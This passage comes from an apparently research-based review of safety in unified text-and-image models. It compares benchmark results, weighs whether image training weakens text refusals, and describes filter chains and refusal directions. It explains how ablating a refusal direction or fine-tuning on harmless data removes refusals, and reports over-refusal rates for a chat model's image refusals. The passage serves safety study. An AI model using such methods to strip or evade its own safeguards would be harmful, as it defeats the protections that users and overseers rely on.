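This matters for Lee and colleagues' claim that image tasks are "consistently more vulnerable" than text tasks. The claim is nearly true of new images and written requests. But averaged over all the tasks each model supports, unsafe-output rates are higher for text than for images in three of the twelve models: Nexus-Gen (42.5 against 32.6 percent), UniWorld-V1 (46.8 against 42.4) and, narrowly, OmniGen2 (37.2 against 36.1). These models are probably just worse than the others at the harder image tasks, not more cautious with pictures.

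### Uni-SafeBench points both ways

Peng and colleagues publish the share of answers that pass both their contextual and intrinsic tests. The table instead gives the share that failed at least one, so that higher numbers are worse, as in UniSAFE. Harmon and Tar-1.5B are small open unified models.

| Model | Unsafe text | Unsafe new images | Gap in points | Gap in UniSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | 83.8% | 23.8% | −60.0 | – |
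| Emu3 | 82.7% | 29.2% | −53.5 | – |
| BAGEL | 48.6% | 36.4% | −12.2 | +12.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 36.5% | 33.8% | −2.7 | +13.8 |
| Harmon | 20.3% | 27.7% | +7.4 | – |
| Tar-1.5B | 12.4% | 31.3% | +18.9 | – |
| Show-o2 | 10.6% | 34.1% | +23.5 | +11.7 |

The image column varies little, with all seven models between 24 and 36 percent, while the text column runs from 11 to 84 percent. Whether a model looks worse at drawing or at writing therefore depends almost entirely on its text. The images from JanusFlow and Emu3 are not especially safe, but they compare well with the models' text, which is very unsafe because the models refused only 1 and 2 percent of the written requests.

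Three models appear in both benchmarks, so their gaps between text and image safety are a good test of how much the choice of requests matters. BAGEL's images are 12 points less safe than its text in UniSAFE but 12 points safer in Uni-SafeBench. From UniSAFE to Uni-SafeBench, Janus-Pro's gap almost disappears and Show-o2's doubles.

The wording of the text requests explains a good part of this. Peng and colleagues based their writing task on AdvBench, a widely used collection of openly harmful instructions, which they extended. Show-o2 refused 52 percent of these requests, and only 11 percent of its answers were unsafe. UniSAFE's requests sound like routine work, and Show-o2 refused none of them and wrote harmful text 54 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to decline requests that sound harmful, which helps only in the first benchmark. BAGEL refused only 7 percent of all Uni-SafeBench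 requests, so the wording made less difference to it, and its unsafe-text rates are similar in the two benchmarks (49 and 55 percent).

UniSAFE and Uni-SafeBench also get different results because their image requests and judging differ. BAGEL's unsafe-output rate for new images is 67 percent in UniSAFE and 36 percent in Uni-SafeBench. Peng and colleagues' larger judge model was stricter with new and edited images but hardly stricter with text. Using it would therefore move the gaps in the table towards those in UniSAFE, though not necessarily far enough to reverse BAGEL's gap.

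In both benchmarks, 55 percent of BAGEL's edited pictures were unsafe, which is probably a coincidence, given the different requests and judges. BAGEL was much less safe when it edited pictures than when it drew new ones in Uni-SafeBench, but safer in UniSAFE. Editing doesn't seem to be inherently more or less dangerous than drawing from scratch.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is the most interesting model in Uni-SafeBench for our question because Peng and colleagues list it for both text and image tasks. It was safe in 87 percent of all cases and in about 92 percent of those where it answered questions about images, so its safe rate across writing, drawing and editing combined must have been about 80 percent. If it wrote as safely as it answered questions about images, only about 68 percent of its new and edited pictures were safe. That figure depends on a guess about its writing, but it fits Peng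 and colleagues' finding that even the closed models lacked adequate safeguards for image editing. If the figure is right, a gap between text and images exists within a single commercial model, not only between two models with the same brand name.

### How much of image safety is bad drawing?

The open models in Uni-SafeBench fulfilled only 15 to 22 percent of the harmful picture requests, according to the contextual test. Refusals are unlikely to explain the rest, because Lee and colleagues found none in the open models they tested, which include three of these seven. In most of the remaining cases, the model must have drawn something too vague, too garbled or too far from the request to count as harmful. The judge may also have missed harm in some of the pictures.

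If that is right, models that draw better should also draw more harmful pictures. Peng and colleagues also ran the models on T2I-CompBench, which tests how accurately a model draws a complicated description. JanusFlow scored lowest (0.318) and drew the safest pictures, while Show-o2 (0.392) and BAGEL (0.375) scored highest and drew the least safe ones. Across the seven models in the table above, the correlation between the drawing score and the unsafe-image rate is about 0.9, or close to 0.8 without JanusFlow.

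Seven models is a small sample, and their scores are close together, but the relationship is much clearer than among the four models in UniSAFE. It suggests that the safe image rates of open models largely reflect their limited ability to generate images.

Show-o's harmless answers suggest that the same caution applies to text. Its gap of 45 points and JanusFlow's gap of minus 60 points are both too large to be a good guide to the models' policies.

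### Which harms are worse in pictures?

An overall gap can also hide gaps in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues found relatively few failures on sexual and disturbing content for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and OmniGen2 combined. Failures were most frequent on illicit and dangerous activities, in both text and images, and on one of the three kinds of violence they tested in images.

They also measured how much each model's unsafe-output rate varies between kinds of harm, as a fraction of its average rate. For Gemini 2.5, this figure was 0.33 for text and 0.16 for new images. GPT-5 and OmniGen2 also varied more in text. Differences in how thoroughly developers trained models to refuse each kind of harm can't fully explain this pattern, because OmniGen2 shows it without refusing anything. Some kinds of harmful text may be easier to write than others.

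Uni-SafeBench gives a detailed breakdown only for BAGEL. The breakdown doesn't cover written responses to text-only prompts, and the closest text figures are for harmful questions that came with a harmless picture. The table gives the unsafe-output rates, with the number of requests in brackets.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe text | Unsafe new images |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 93% (60) | 37% (30) |
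| Sexual content | 80% (15) | 53% (30) |
| Blood and violence | 53% (60) | 27% (30) |
| Self-harm | 43% (21) | 80% (30) |
| Dangerous behaviour | 35% (40) | 60% (30) |

BAGEL was much less safe in text than in images on illegal activities, but the reverse was true for self-harm. The samples are small, so the true value behind the 80 percent figure for self-harm images could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 91 percent. Even so, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

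Peng and colleagues infer from the self-harm and dangerous-behaviour results that BAGEL lacks a robust understanding of physical harm. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that text and images cause harm in different ways. A text about an illegal activity is dangerous mainly because it can explain how to carry it out, and a drawing of a burglary explains very little. But a picture of self-harm can itself distress or encourage a vulnerable person, and a model needs no special knowledge to draw one. In text, BAGEL could respond to a question about self-harm with something harmless or even supportive.

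The figures for violence are harder to reconcile. In UniSAFE, one kind of violence was among the worst categories for images, but in Uni-SafeBench, BAGEL's pictures of blood and violence were among its safer ones. The two benchmarks tested different models and defined violence differently. Uni-SafeBench's category centres on visible gore and physical fights, while in UniSAFE a knife attack can count as violence before anyone is hurt. A threatening gesture is probably easier to draw convincingly than a realistic wound.

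### Unified models against diffusion models

Researchers can also find out what understanding contributes by comparing unified models with generators that only draw. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested five unified models (BAGEL, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) and two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model that can't converse or answer questions about pictures.

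The study used 1,184 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. Most came from the message board 4chan and from a website where people share image prompts. Another 30 followed a fixed template with a harmful phrase in the middle, and 30 more were longer versions of these in full sentences. Each model drew ten pictures per prompt with all outside filters switched off, which gave 82,880 pictures. OpenAI's moderation service then labelled the pictures. Its labels matched human labels for 89 percent of a sample of 400.

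On the longer template prompts, 28 percent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20 percent of those from its faster Turbo version were unsafe. The unified models ranged from 30 percent for TokenFlow to 61 percent for Janus-Pro. Leng and colleagues found that the diffusion models scored lower on the other sets too, and concluded that unified models are considerably more prone to producing unsafe images.

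They attribute this to unified models understanding the prompts better. When 4chan users write in slang or insult a place figuratively, Stable Diffusion often draws the words themselves or a jumble of pixels. Janus and VILA-U drew a filthy, run-down place in response to one such insult. The moderation service labels garbled pictures as safe, so a model looks safer when it fails to understand a prompt.

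Leng and colleagues tested this with 50 of the 4chan prompts and harmless versions in which they changed only the offensive words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures for 80 percent of the harmful prompts and 76 percent of the harmless ones, while no unified model exceeded 6 percent on either set. The damage therefore had little to do with the harmful words. It strongly affected the safety scores, because the service labelled 99.4 percent of the damaged pictures from harmful prompts as safe.

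A rough correction for damaged pictures could erase Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's apparent safety advantage over most of the unified models. On the full set of 4chan prompts, with an outside filter in place, 2.7 percent of its pictures were unsafe, compared with 10 to 15 percent for four of the unified models and 37 percent for VILA-U. If four-fifths of its pictures were damaged, as in the sample, then about 13 percent of the intact ones were unsafe. The Turbo version would still look safer, at about 4 percent. The correction is probably too strong, because Leng and colleagues chose the 50 prompts in the sample for their complicated language.

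The experiment shows convincingly that the images were damaged, but less convincingly that the models failed to understand the prompts. One of the harmless prompts asks only for a man hugging someone's girlfriend, which is a simple idea. A diffusion model that garbles three-quarters of such requests may have trouble with the casual style of the sentences, or with some setting of the test, rather than with their meaning. Better evidence comes from a Chinese translation of the longer template prompts. The two versions of Stable Diffusion produced no unsafe pictures from these, clearly because they couldn't read Chinese, while Janus, Janus-Pro and VILA-U still produced them 18 to 24 percent of the time.

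The broader conclusion about unified and diffusion models is also weaker than it first appears, because the results don't separate the two groups cleanly. Leng and colleagues repeated the labelling with a second classifier, which had agreed with the human labels in only 73.5 percent of cases. On the longer template prompts, it rated 38 percent of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures unsafe, but only 31 percent of Janus's. Another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, reached 49 percent on the short template prompts, above both Janus and TokenFlow. Some differences remain, as Janus-Pro and VILA-U still scored above both versions of Stable Diffusion on every set.

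Leng and colleagues did not test the models' text, so their results can't show whether a model draws what it would refuse to write. They do help interpret the gaps in the two benchmarks. As unified models get better at working out what a user means, more of their pictures will match the request, including when the request is harmful, even if their policy stays the same. Better understanding could also help a model recognise harmful requests, but the model can use this only if it has some way to decline them.

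## Does learning to generate images weaken text refusals?

Unified models usually write harmful text more often than the language models their developers started from. It is much less clear whether learning to generate images causes this, because further training on harmless text can have the same effect and the published comparisons don't separate the two causes.

Unified models depend heavily on the safety behavior they inherit from their text model. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) notes that models with image inputs typically take their safety from the text backbone and get little dedicated safety training. According to Peng and colleagues, current unified models generally get no extra safety training after they learn to generate images. If learning to generate images weakens their refusals, there is usually no later training to correct it.

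### Unified models and their backbones

Peng and colleagues sent the 630 harmful written requests in Uni-SafeBench to unified models and to the safety-trained Qwen models they list as those models' backbones. "Safe" in the table means an answer passed both of their safety tests. Tar-7B is a larger version of Tar-1.5B.

| Model | Backbone | Safe answers | Change in points | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
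| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 98.1% | – | 27.3% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% | −8.7 | 51.9% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% | −32.1 | 30.8% |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | −46.7 | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | – | 96.5% | – | – |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.6% | −8.9 | 50.3% |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 79.7% | −16.8 | 42.7% |

All five unified models are less safe than their backbones, by margins too large to be due to chance. Show-o2, Tar-7B and BAGEL all started from the same model and learned to generate images, but BAGEL's safety fell more than five times as much as Show-o2's. How developers train a unified model therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it generates images. BAGEL's safety also fell the most, even though it has separate parameters for understanding and generation, which should have partly protected its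 refusals from the image training.

The table doesn't show a simple loss of refusals either, since Show-o2 explicitly refused almost twice as often as Qwen but was less safe. Qwen answered about 71 percent of the requests harmlessly without explicitly refusing, while the three larger unified models did so for only 38 to 44 percent. These three models may have partly lost the ability to give harmless answers to harmful requests.

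Commercial products can generate images and still respond safely in text. In these cases, 98.1 percent of GPT-4o's text responses and 99.0 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's were safe, although Gemini's rate was only 66.9 percent for new images and 52.4 percent for edited ones. Filters around these models may partly explain the text results.

### The first word of the answer

The first token of an answer strongly affects the rest. A reply that opens with "Sorry" will probably become a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" probably won't. Peng and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that three models gave to every possible first token after each of the 630 requests. They report three main measures:

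- *Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. If *p* is the probability of a token, entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain, and ln *k* when *k* tokens are equally likely.
- *Refusal mass* is the total probability of the tokens that open a refusal.
- *Refusal margin* measures how strongly those tokens compete with the alternatives.

Peng and colleagues describe the margin only in words, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, give a formula for a very similar measure:

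- margin = (highest logit of any refusal token) − (highest logit of any compliance token)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. If one token's logit is *d* higher than another's, that token is e^*d* times as likely. A positive margin therefore favours refusal, and a negative one favours compliance.

| Model | Entropy | Probability of the likeliest token | Refusal mass | Refusal margin |
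|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.971 | 0.942 | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.857 | 0.173 | −6.4 |
| BAGEL | 2.880 | 0.287 | 0.00002 | −11.9 |

Qwen's first token was almost completely predictable, and it was nearly always a refusal token. If the margins are differences between logits, Qwen's most likely refusal token was typically about 1,900 times as likely as the most likely other token. BAGEL's most likely refusal token was about 150,000 times less likely than the most likely other token. BAGEL's first token was also very hard to predict. Its entropy of 2.88, if calculated with natural logarithms, corresponds to a choice between about 18 equally likely tokens.

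Tar-7B's averages probably combine two kinds of response. If it had given refusal tokens a probability of 0.173 after every request, its average margin would have been around −1.6, not −6.4. The numbers fit better if the probability was close to one for roughly a sixth of requests and close to zero for the rest. Tar-7B may therefore have kept its ability to refuse requests involving some kinds of harm and lost it for others.

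Peng and colleagues suggest that turning a language model into a unified model, which they call unification, creates a conflict between precise safety responses and the variety that generation needs. Tar also occasionally produced image tokens in answers that should have been pure text, which they treat as a minor sign of interference. Both ideas are plausible, but a flatter distribution isn't unsafe in itself, because the probability could be spread over different wordings of a refusal.

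### Why did Qwen refuse only 27 percent of the requests?

The first-token results are hard to reconcile with the same models' answers. With a refusal mass of 0.942, Qwen should have started about 593 of its 630 answers with a refusal token, but the judge model counted only about 172 explicit refusals.

Part of the discrepancy could arise because some tokens can begin both refusals and harmless answers. For example, "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I'd suggest talking to someone you trust". The judge counts a harmless answer without an explicit refusal as safe, so Qwen can be safe in 98.1 percent of cases with a refusal rate of 27.3 percent. But this would explain the whole discrepancy only if nearly all of Qwen's harmless answers began with a token from the refusal list. Alternatively, the judge may have labelled some short refusals as harmless answers, which would leave the safety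 score unchanged. The judge agreed with human experts on 97.6 percent of written answers, so such errors are unlikely to have been common across all models, but Qwen's style could still have caused them.

Ambiguous tokens can't explain the discrepancies in the other two models, which refused more requests than their refusal mass predicts. Tar-7B's refusal mass predicts about 109 refusals, but the judge found about 194. BAGEL's predicts almost none, but the model refused about 102 requests. Many of BAGEL's refusals must have begun with words that aren't on the list, unless the first-token test presented the requests in a different format.

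*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that programs that search answers for refusal phrases undercount refusals after further training, because the model's style changes. A fixed list of opening tokens is likely to have the same weakness. The experiment is good evidence that Tar-7B and BAGEL no longer begin their answers as Qwen does, but it makes their loss of refusals look more complete than it was. When only explicit refusals are counted, Tar-7B refuses slightly more often than Qwen.

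### Was there any safety to lose?

Peng and colleagues also compare Janus-Pro with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a model that understands images but can't generate them. Janus-Pro was safe in 63.5 percent of the text cases and DeepSeek-VL-Chat in 97.8 percent. This 34-point gap can't be attributed to image generation alone, because DeepSeek-VL-Chat had received safety training, while Janus-Pro's developers started from a base language model. DeepSeek-VL-Base is a fairer comparison because it had neither safety training nor the ability to generate images.

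| Model | Draws | Safety training | Safe, text request | Safe, harmful question with a harmless picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | No | Yes | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | No | No | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Janus-Pro | Yes | No | 63.5% | 46.0% |

On text requests, Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL-Base are 1.3 points apart, well within the margin of error of about 5 points. They also refused almost equally often (39.8 and 40.3 percent). Janus-Pro had no safety training to lose, so this pair doesn't support the claim that learning to generate images weakens refusals.

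Janus-Pro does worse in the last column. It was 15 points less safe than DeepSeek-VL-Base when a harmful question came with a harmless picture, and somewhat less safe on the benchmark's three other kinds of image question. Learning to generate images may have made it less safe here. But Janus-Pro also scored much higher on a general test of image understanding (0.67 against 0.49), and a model that understands a picture better can give a more useful answer to a harmful question about it. The two models' training also differed in other ways.

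Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct is another possible control because it understands images but can't generate them. It was safe in 98.7 percent of the text cases, which suggests that adding image understanding need not weaken refusals. But its developers also gave it safety training, so we can't tell from its score how safe it would have been without that training.

Peng and colleagues say in their abstract that unification "significantly degrades" the safety of the underlying language model, but in an appendix they say only that the model's original alignment is "not reliably preserved". They also explain there that "unification-induced safety degradation" refers to the whole process, including changes to the architecture, training data and training objectives, and that they don't attribute the loss to any single factor. The appendix's account is a fair reading of their Qwen results and is much easier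 to defend than the abstract's.

### Show-o and its successor

Lee and colleagues present Show-o2 as a better model than Show-o but a less safe one. In UniSAFE, the unsafe-output rate rose from 15.5 to 54.1 percent for written requests, from 5.3 to 39.9 percent for questions about images, and from 0 to 13.2 percent for requests that appear inside an image. The rate for new pictures rose by only about 5 percentage points.

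Show-o and Show-o2 can both generate images, so we can't use the difference between them to measure how learning to generate images affects text refusals. They also have different backbones. Show-o uses Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model, and Show-o2 uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues suspect that the backbone partly explains the difference, because Qwen2.5 had the highest baseline risk in their tests.

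In UniSAFE's results, however, the Qwen model with text outputs is Qwen2.5-VL, which is related to Show-o2's backbone, and several other models wrote harmful text more often than it did. The backbone itself, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was very safe in Uni-SafeBench. The increase is probably due more to UniSAFE's routine-sounding requests and Show-o's limited writing ability than to the safety of the backbones.

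UniSAFE contains a better comparison, which Lee and colleagues don't discuss in this context. BLIP3-o, another open unified model, combines a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with a separately trained image generator. BLIP3-o wrote harmful text in response to 47.7 percent of written requests, and Qwen2.5-VL did so for 48.7 percent. Because the text backbone did not change, the 1-point difference is probably noise. A model can therefore learn to generate images with no effect on its text if the training leaves the backbone unchanged.

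UniSAFE is poorly suited to detecting a loss of refusals in models that do change their backbones. Qwen2.5-VL refused none of UniSAFE's harmful requests, so a unified model built from it could not refuse fewer.

### Harmless text can do the same damage

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Guo and colleagues found that as few as 100 harmless text examples could raise the unsafe-output rate of safety-trained models from nearly zero to as much as 85.7 percent. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent in their comparison. Randomly chosen examples weakened safety about as much as examples whose training signal conflicted most with it, so a few unusually damaging examples can't be the main cause.

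They also measured the refusal margin inside a model before and after training on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The refusal signal remained after training, but the compliance signal had become stronger, and the margin no longer turned positive near the output. Tar-7B and BAGEL show a similar reversal in the first-token experiment. The reversal is therefore not specific evidence of damage from image generation, since it also occurs in a model whose further training used only text.

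A few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals, and adding a fixed refusal-style opening to responses cut the unsafe-output rate by 50 percent without any training. If BAGEL has the same kind of problem, it may still recognise that many of the requests it answers are unsafe.

Other studies found similar effects, some of them smaller. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) is closer to the case of unified models. It used safe data to train LLaMA-2-Chat 7B to understand images, but not to generate them. As training went on, the model's rate of unsafe outputs on text benchmarks rose, while its general helpfulness hardly changed.

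Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always cause a lasting loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from the Llama and Qwen families on five harmless data sets and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. After training on tasks with checkable answers, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average than at the start. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and Qwen3-4B had become safer. Measuring safety only once, in the middle of training, would have made the models look much less safe.

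Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some of the apparent damage was measurement error. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3, a judge model, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Similar errors could affect the results for Tar-7B, which produces stray image tokens. When Peng and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a larger judge, the two judges agreed on 87 percent of Tar-7B's texts and on more than 95 percent for the other models they checked. With the larger judge, Tar-7B's unsafe rate in the contextual test fell from 25.7 to 21.0 percent, while BAGEL's rose from 46.3 to 49.0 percent. Judge error might therefore explain a little of Tar-7B's loss, but hardly any of BAGEL's.

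### A test that could isolate image generation

The evidence fits a fairly ordinary explanation, in which developers take a model that refuses, train it on a large amount of new material with too few refusals in it, and end up with a model that refuses less. Learning to draw could still add to the damage. To find out, researchers would have to start from one safety-trained checkpoint and train copies of it under the same conditions:

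- one copy on the text and image-understanding data only
- one copy on the same data plus image generation
- one copy on the same data plus enough extra text to match the amount of training in the image-generation copy

The original checkpoint would serve as the baseline. The second and third copies would have had the same amount of extra training, so the difference between them would be the best estimate of the effect of learning to generate images. Image generation itself would be the cause if only the copy that generates images became unsafe, whereas the extra training would be the cause if both copies became equally unsafe.

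*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* concerns only text, but it is a useful template for the details of an experiment. The paper fine-tunes Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 maths problems and repeats this with five random samples of the data, each time using the same sample for every method it compares. It tests each model on 420 harmful requests and 350 harmless ones, to distinguish a model that has become safer from one that just refuses more. A judge model from a different family labels the refusals.

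For a unified model, researchers should also test at several points during training, since safety can fall and recover, and check that the answers still make sense. Training three copies of a large model takes a lot of compute. Developers who have kept intermediate checkpoints could already do a test that needs less, by measuring text refusals just before and just after image generation enters the training data. A sudden drop would suggest that learning to generate images weakens refusals, though other changes in the data at the same stage could also cause it.

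## Where is the decision to refuse made?

Where the decision is made depends on the system's design. A model that produces text and images in one stream of tokens can refuse in text instead of generating an image. If image generation is a separate mode, it usually starts at once, and the model cannot refuse. In commercial products, filters around the model make many of the decisions about images.

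Suppose the first-aid instructor asks for a photorealistic picture of the casualty's leg. Each design handles this request differently.

### One stream of tokens

Janus-Pro predicts words and image tokens with the same network, so its first token after a request can be the first word of a refusal or a special start-of-image token, which marks the tokens after it as a picture. Safety training can influence which one the model produces, as it does for text output. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes a version of Janus-Pro that, after such training, always responded with either a refusal or a start-of-image token.

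The model decides only once whether to refuse. Lee and colleagues explain that a Janus-Pro picture always consists of 576 image tokens, in a 24-by-24 grid. Once the model starts drawing the leg, it fills the whole grid, however gory the picture becomes.

The software that runs the model can also insert the start-of-image token itself, which leaves the model no chance to refuse, even if it has learned to. *Modal Aphasia* does this in a separate test to study the model's drawing in isolation. A program with a "create image" button might do it because people who press the button expect a picture.

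### A separate image mode

BAGEL, JanusFlow and Show-o2 write text token by token but draw images by refining noise, so there is no next token at which the model could produce a refusal instead of the picture. OmniGen2 has separate programs for chat and for generating and editing images. A request sent to the image program results in a picture because that program doesn't produce written answers.

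The refusal rates in Uni-SafeBench fit this description. Peng and colleagues report an explicit refusal rate of 0.000 for image generation by Emu3, Janus-Pro, JanusFlow, Tar-1.5B, Harmon, Show-o2 and BAGEL. These models refused between 1 and 52 percent of the harmful written requests. BAGEL, the only one also tested on image editing, refused none of those requests either.

The zeros are partly a product of the test, since the judge model's instructions had no refusal label for pictures. But Lee and colleagues found no refusals or error messages from any open model they tested, so the open models probably declined very few image requests, if any.

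Peng and colleagues' claim that the separate image path causes the lack of refusals is less certain. Janus-Pro and Emu3 generate images token by token and could in principle output text instead, yet their refusal rates for images were also zero. A simpler explanation, which would cover both designs, is that nobody had trained these models to refuse image requests, or that the software never gave them the option.

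*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang et al., 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. It tested eight unified models on 1,050 pairs of image-editing requests, each with one possible request and one impossible one. An impossible request might ask the model to dry out the third pond from the left in a picture with only one pond. A model that handles this well says that the edit is impossible and produces no image.

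No model declined more than 1.7 percent of the impossible requests, even in words. Shi and colleagues read the written reasoning of five models and found that at least 96.8 percent of each model's responses went ahead without mentioning the problem. Some models' interfaces produced an image even after a written refusal. Shi and colleagues therefore gave credit for a written refusal even if an image followed, because these models could not have scored otherwise.

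When the prompt explicitly allowed refusal, BAGEL declined 55 percent of the impossible requests in words, up from none. Its success rate on the possible edits fell slightly, from 36.8 to 34.7 percent. BAGEL could evidently recognise many of the impossible requests but didn't refuse them by default. The same prompt had far less effect on UniREdit-BAGEL, a related model that edits much better, which declined only 5.2 percent of the impossible requests.

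Shi and colleagues then trained a version of BAGEL to judge whether an edit was possible before deciding whether to draw. It declined 93.0 percent of the impossible requests and wrongly refused 0.8 percent of the possible ones. It never drew a picture after refusing, and it succeeded on 74.3 percent of the possible edits, more than any of the eight original models.

This result suggests that a model can refuse even if it uses a separate image generator. The model needs to decide whether to refuse before the generator starts, and it can be trained to do so. It's unclear whether this would work as well for harmful requests. Unlike noticing that a pond is missing from a picture, deciding whether an open fracture is too graphic requires the model to apply a policy as well as look at the picture.

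### A chain of safeguards

In ChatGPT, the instructor's request passes through several safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when GPT-4o began to generate images in March of that year, describes the chain:

- The chat model can decline in words instead of starting the image generator.
- If it does call the generator, text and image classifiers check the prompt and can block it.
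- After the generator has drawn the picture, further classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies check the result and can withhold it.

OpenAI added stricter protections for users it believed to be under 18. It also tested the chain with and without the chat model's refusals. The table shows how often the system produced an unsafe output and how often it refused a request that OpenAI's policies allow. (OpenAI publishes the opposite percentages, so that higher is better.)

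| Test prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat model | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| From automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe outputs but more than doubled the over-refusals. The chat model declined many requests that both the filters and OpenAI's policies would have allowed, so two parts of the same product applied different standards to images. In the realistic scenarios, the chat model made very little difference.

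OpenAI's more recent system cards no longer list the chat model's refusals as a separate layer. Images 2.0, from April 2026, uses safety classifiers to refuse some requests before they reach the generator, while Images 2.5 uses a language model. Both systems then check the inputs and the finished image.

OpenAI measured how many rule-breaking pictures the prompt check and image check in Images 2.0 would each catch. It generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader found that 685 of the pictures did. The prompt check would have caught 529 of these, missing nearly a quarter, and the image check would have caught 598. Together they would have caught 658, including 129 that only the image check would have caught and 60 that only the prompt check would have caught.

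In thinking mode, the model tries to turn a harmful request into a safe one, and 6.7 percent of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0 percent in standard mode. But the filters caught a smaller share of those pictures, 87.5 percent instead of 96.1 percent, possibly because the violations that remain in thinking mode are subtler and harder to recognise. The share of all pictures that broke the rules and got past both filters was therefore almost the same, at 0.8 percent in thinking mode and 0.9 percent in standard mode. Thinking mode shifts much of the work of stopping violations from the filters to the model without making the final result much safer.

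The system also blocks pictures much more often for some kinds of harm than for others. The table shows OpenAI's results for the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, again on prompts designed to break the rules.

| Kind of harm | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
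| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The filters stop most requests for sexual content. Requests for violence usually produce a picture that the grader considers safe, so a request like the instructor's might well produce a milder scene than the one described. Among cases that did not end in a safe picture, the filters stopped about 99 percent of those involving sexual content, but only 78 percent of those involving wrongdoing.

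### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 seen from outside

Lee and colleagues counted model-level and system-level refusals separately for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 refused more often than Gemini in every task. When asked for text, GPT-5 wrote most of its refusals itself, while most of Gemini's came from the system. When asked for images, both refused only at the system level.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2025 description, in which the chat model can decline an image request in words, both in ChatGPT and in the API. The test set-up may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues specified the size and quality of GPT-5's pictures in their API calls, so they may have requested image generation in a way that gave the chat model little opportunity to answer. If so, the same request in a ChatGPT conversation might have received a written refusal.

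The distinction between model-level and system-level refusals also fits newer systems less well. In Images 2.5, a language model can refuse a request, but a separate model draws the pictures. An outside tester classifies such a refusal as model-level or system-level depending on what the user sees.

Two products are too few to show whether a product is more consistent when the same kind of safeguard covers text and images. Gemini 2.5, which relied mainly on system-level refusals for both, had a smaller safety gap than GPT-5 (8 against 20 points), but only because its text was much less safe than GPT-5's. The comparison does show that similar refusal mechanisms don't guarantee good results.

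### Finding refusal inside a model

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Harmful and harmless requests produce different activations on average. The difference between the two averages gives a *refusal direction*, along which the activations shift when the model leans towards refusing:

- refusal direction *r* = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests), scaled to length 1

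A researcher can then remove this direction from an activation *x* while the model is running:

- new activation = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

The term *x* · *r* measures how far the activation *x* points in the refusal direction *r*. If removing this direction from the activation makes the model less likely to refuse, its refusals depend on that direction at that layer. Adding the direction to the activations for a harmless request should make the model more likely to refuse it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* proposes strengthening the direction as a safeguard.

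Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, applied this method to five models that understand speech. Each has an audio encoder and a connector, which converts the encoder's output into a form that the text backbone can use. They tested whether refusals of spoken requests depend on the speech components or on the backbone, using 588 harmful requests read by a synthetic voice, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. A request to write malware, for example, might be paired with a question about how security teams contain it.

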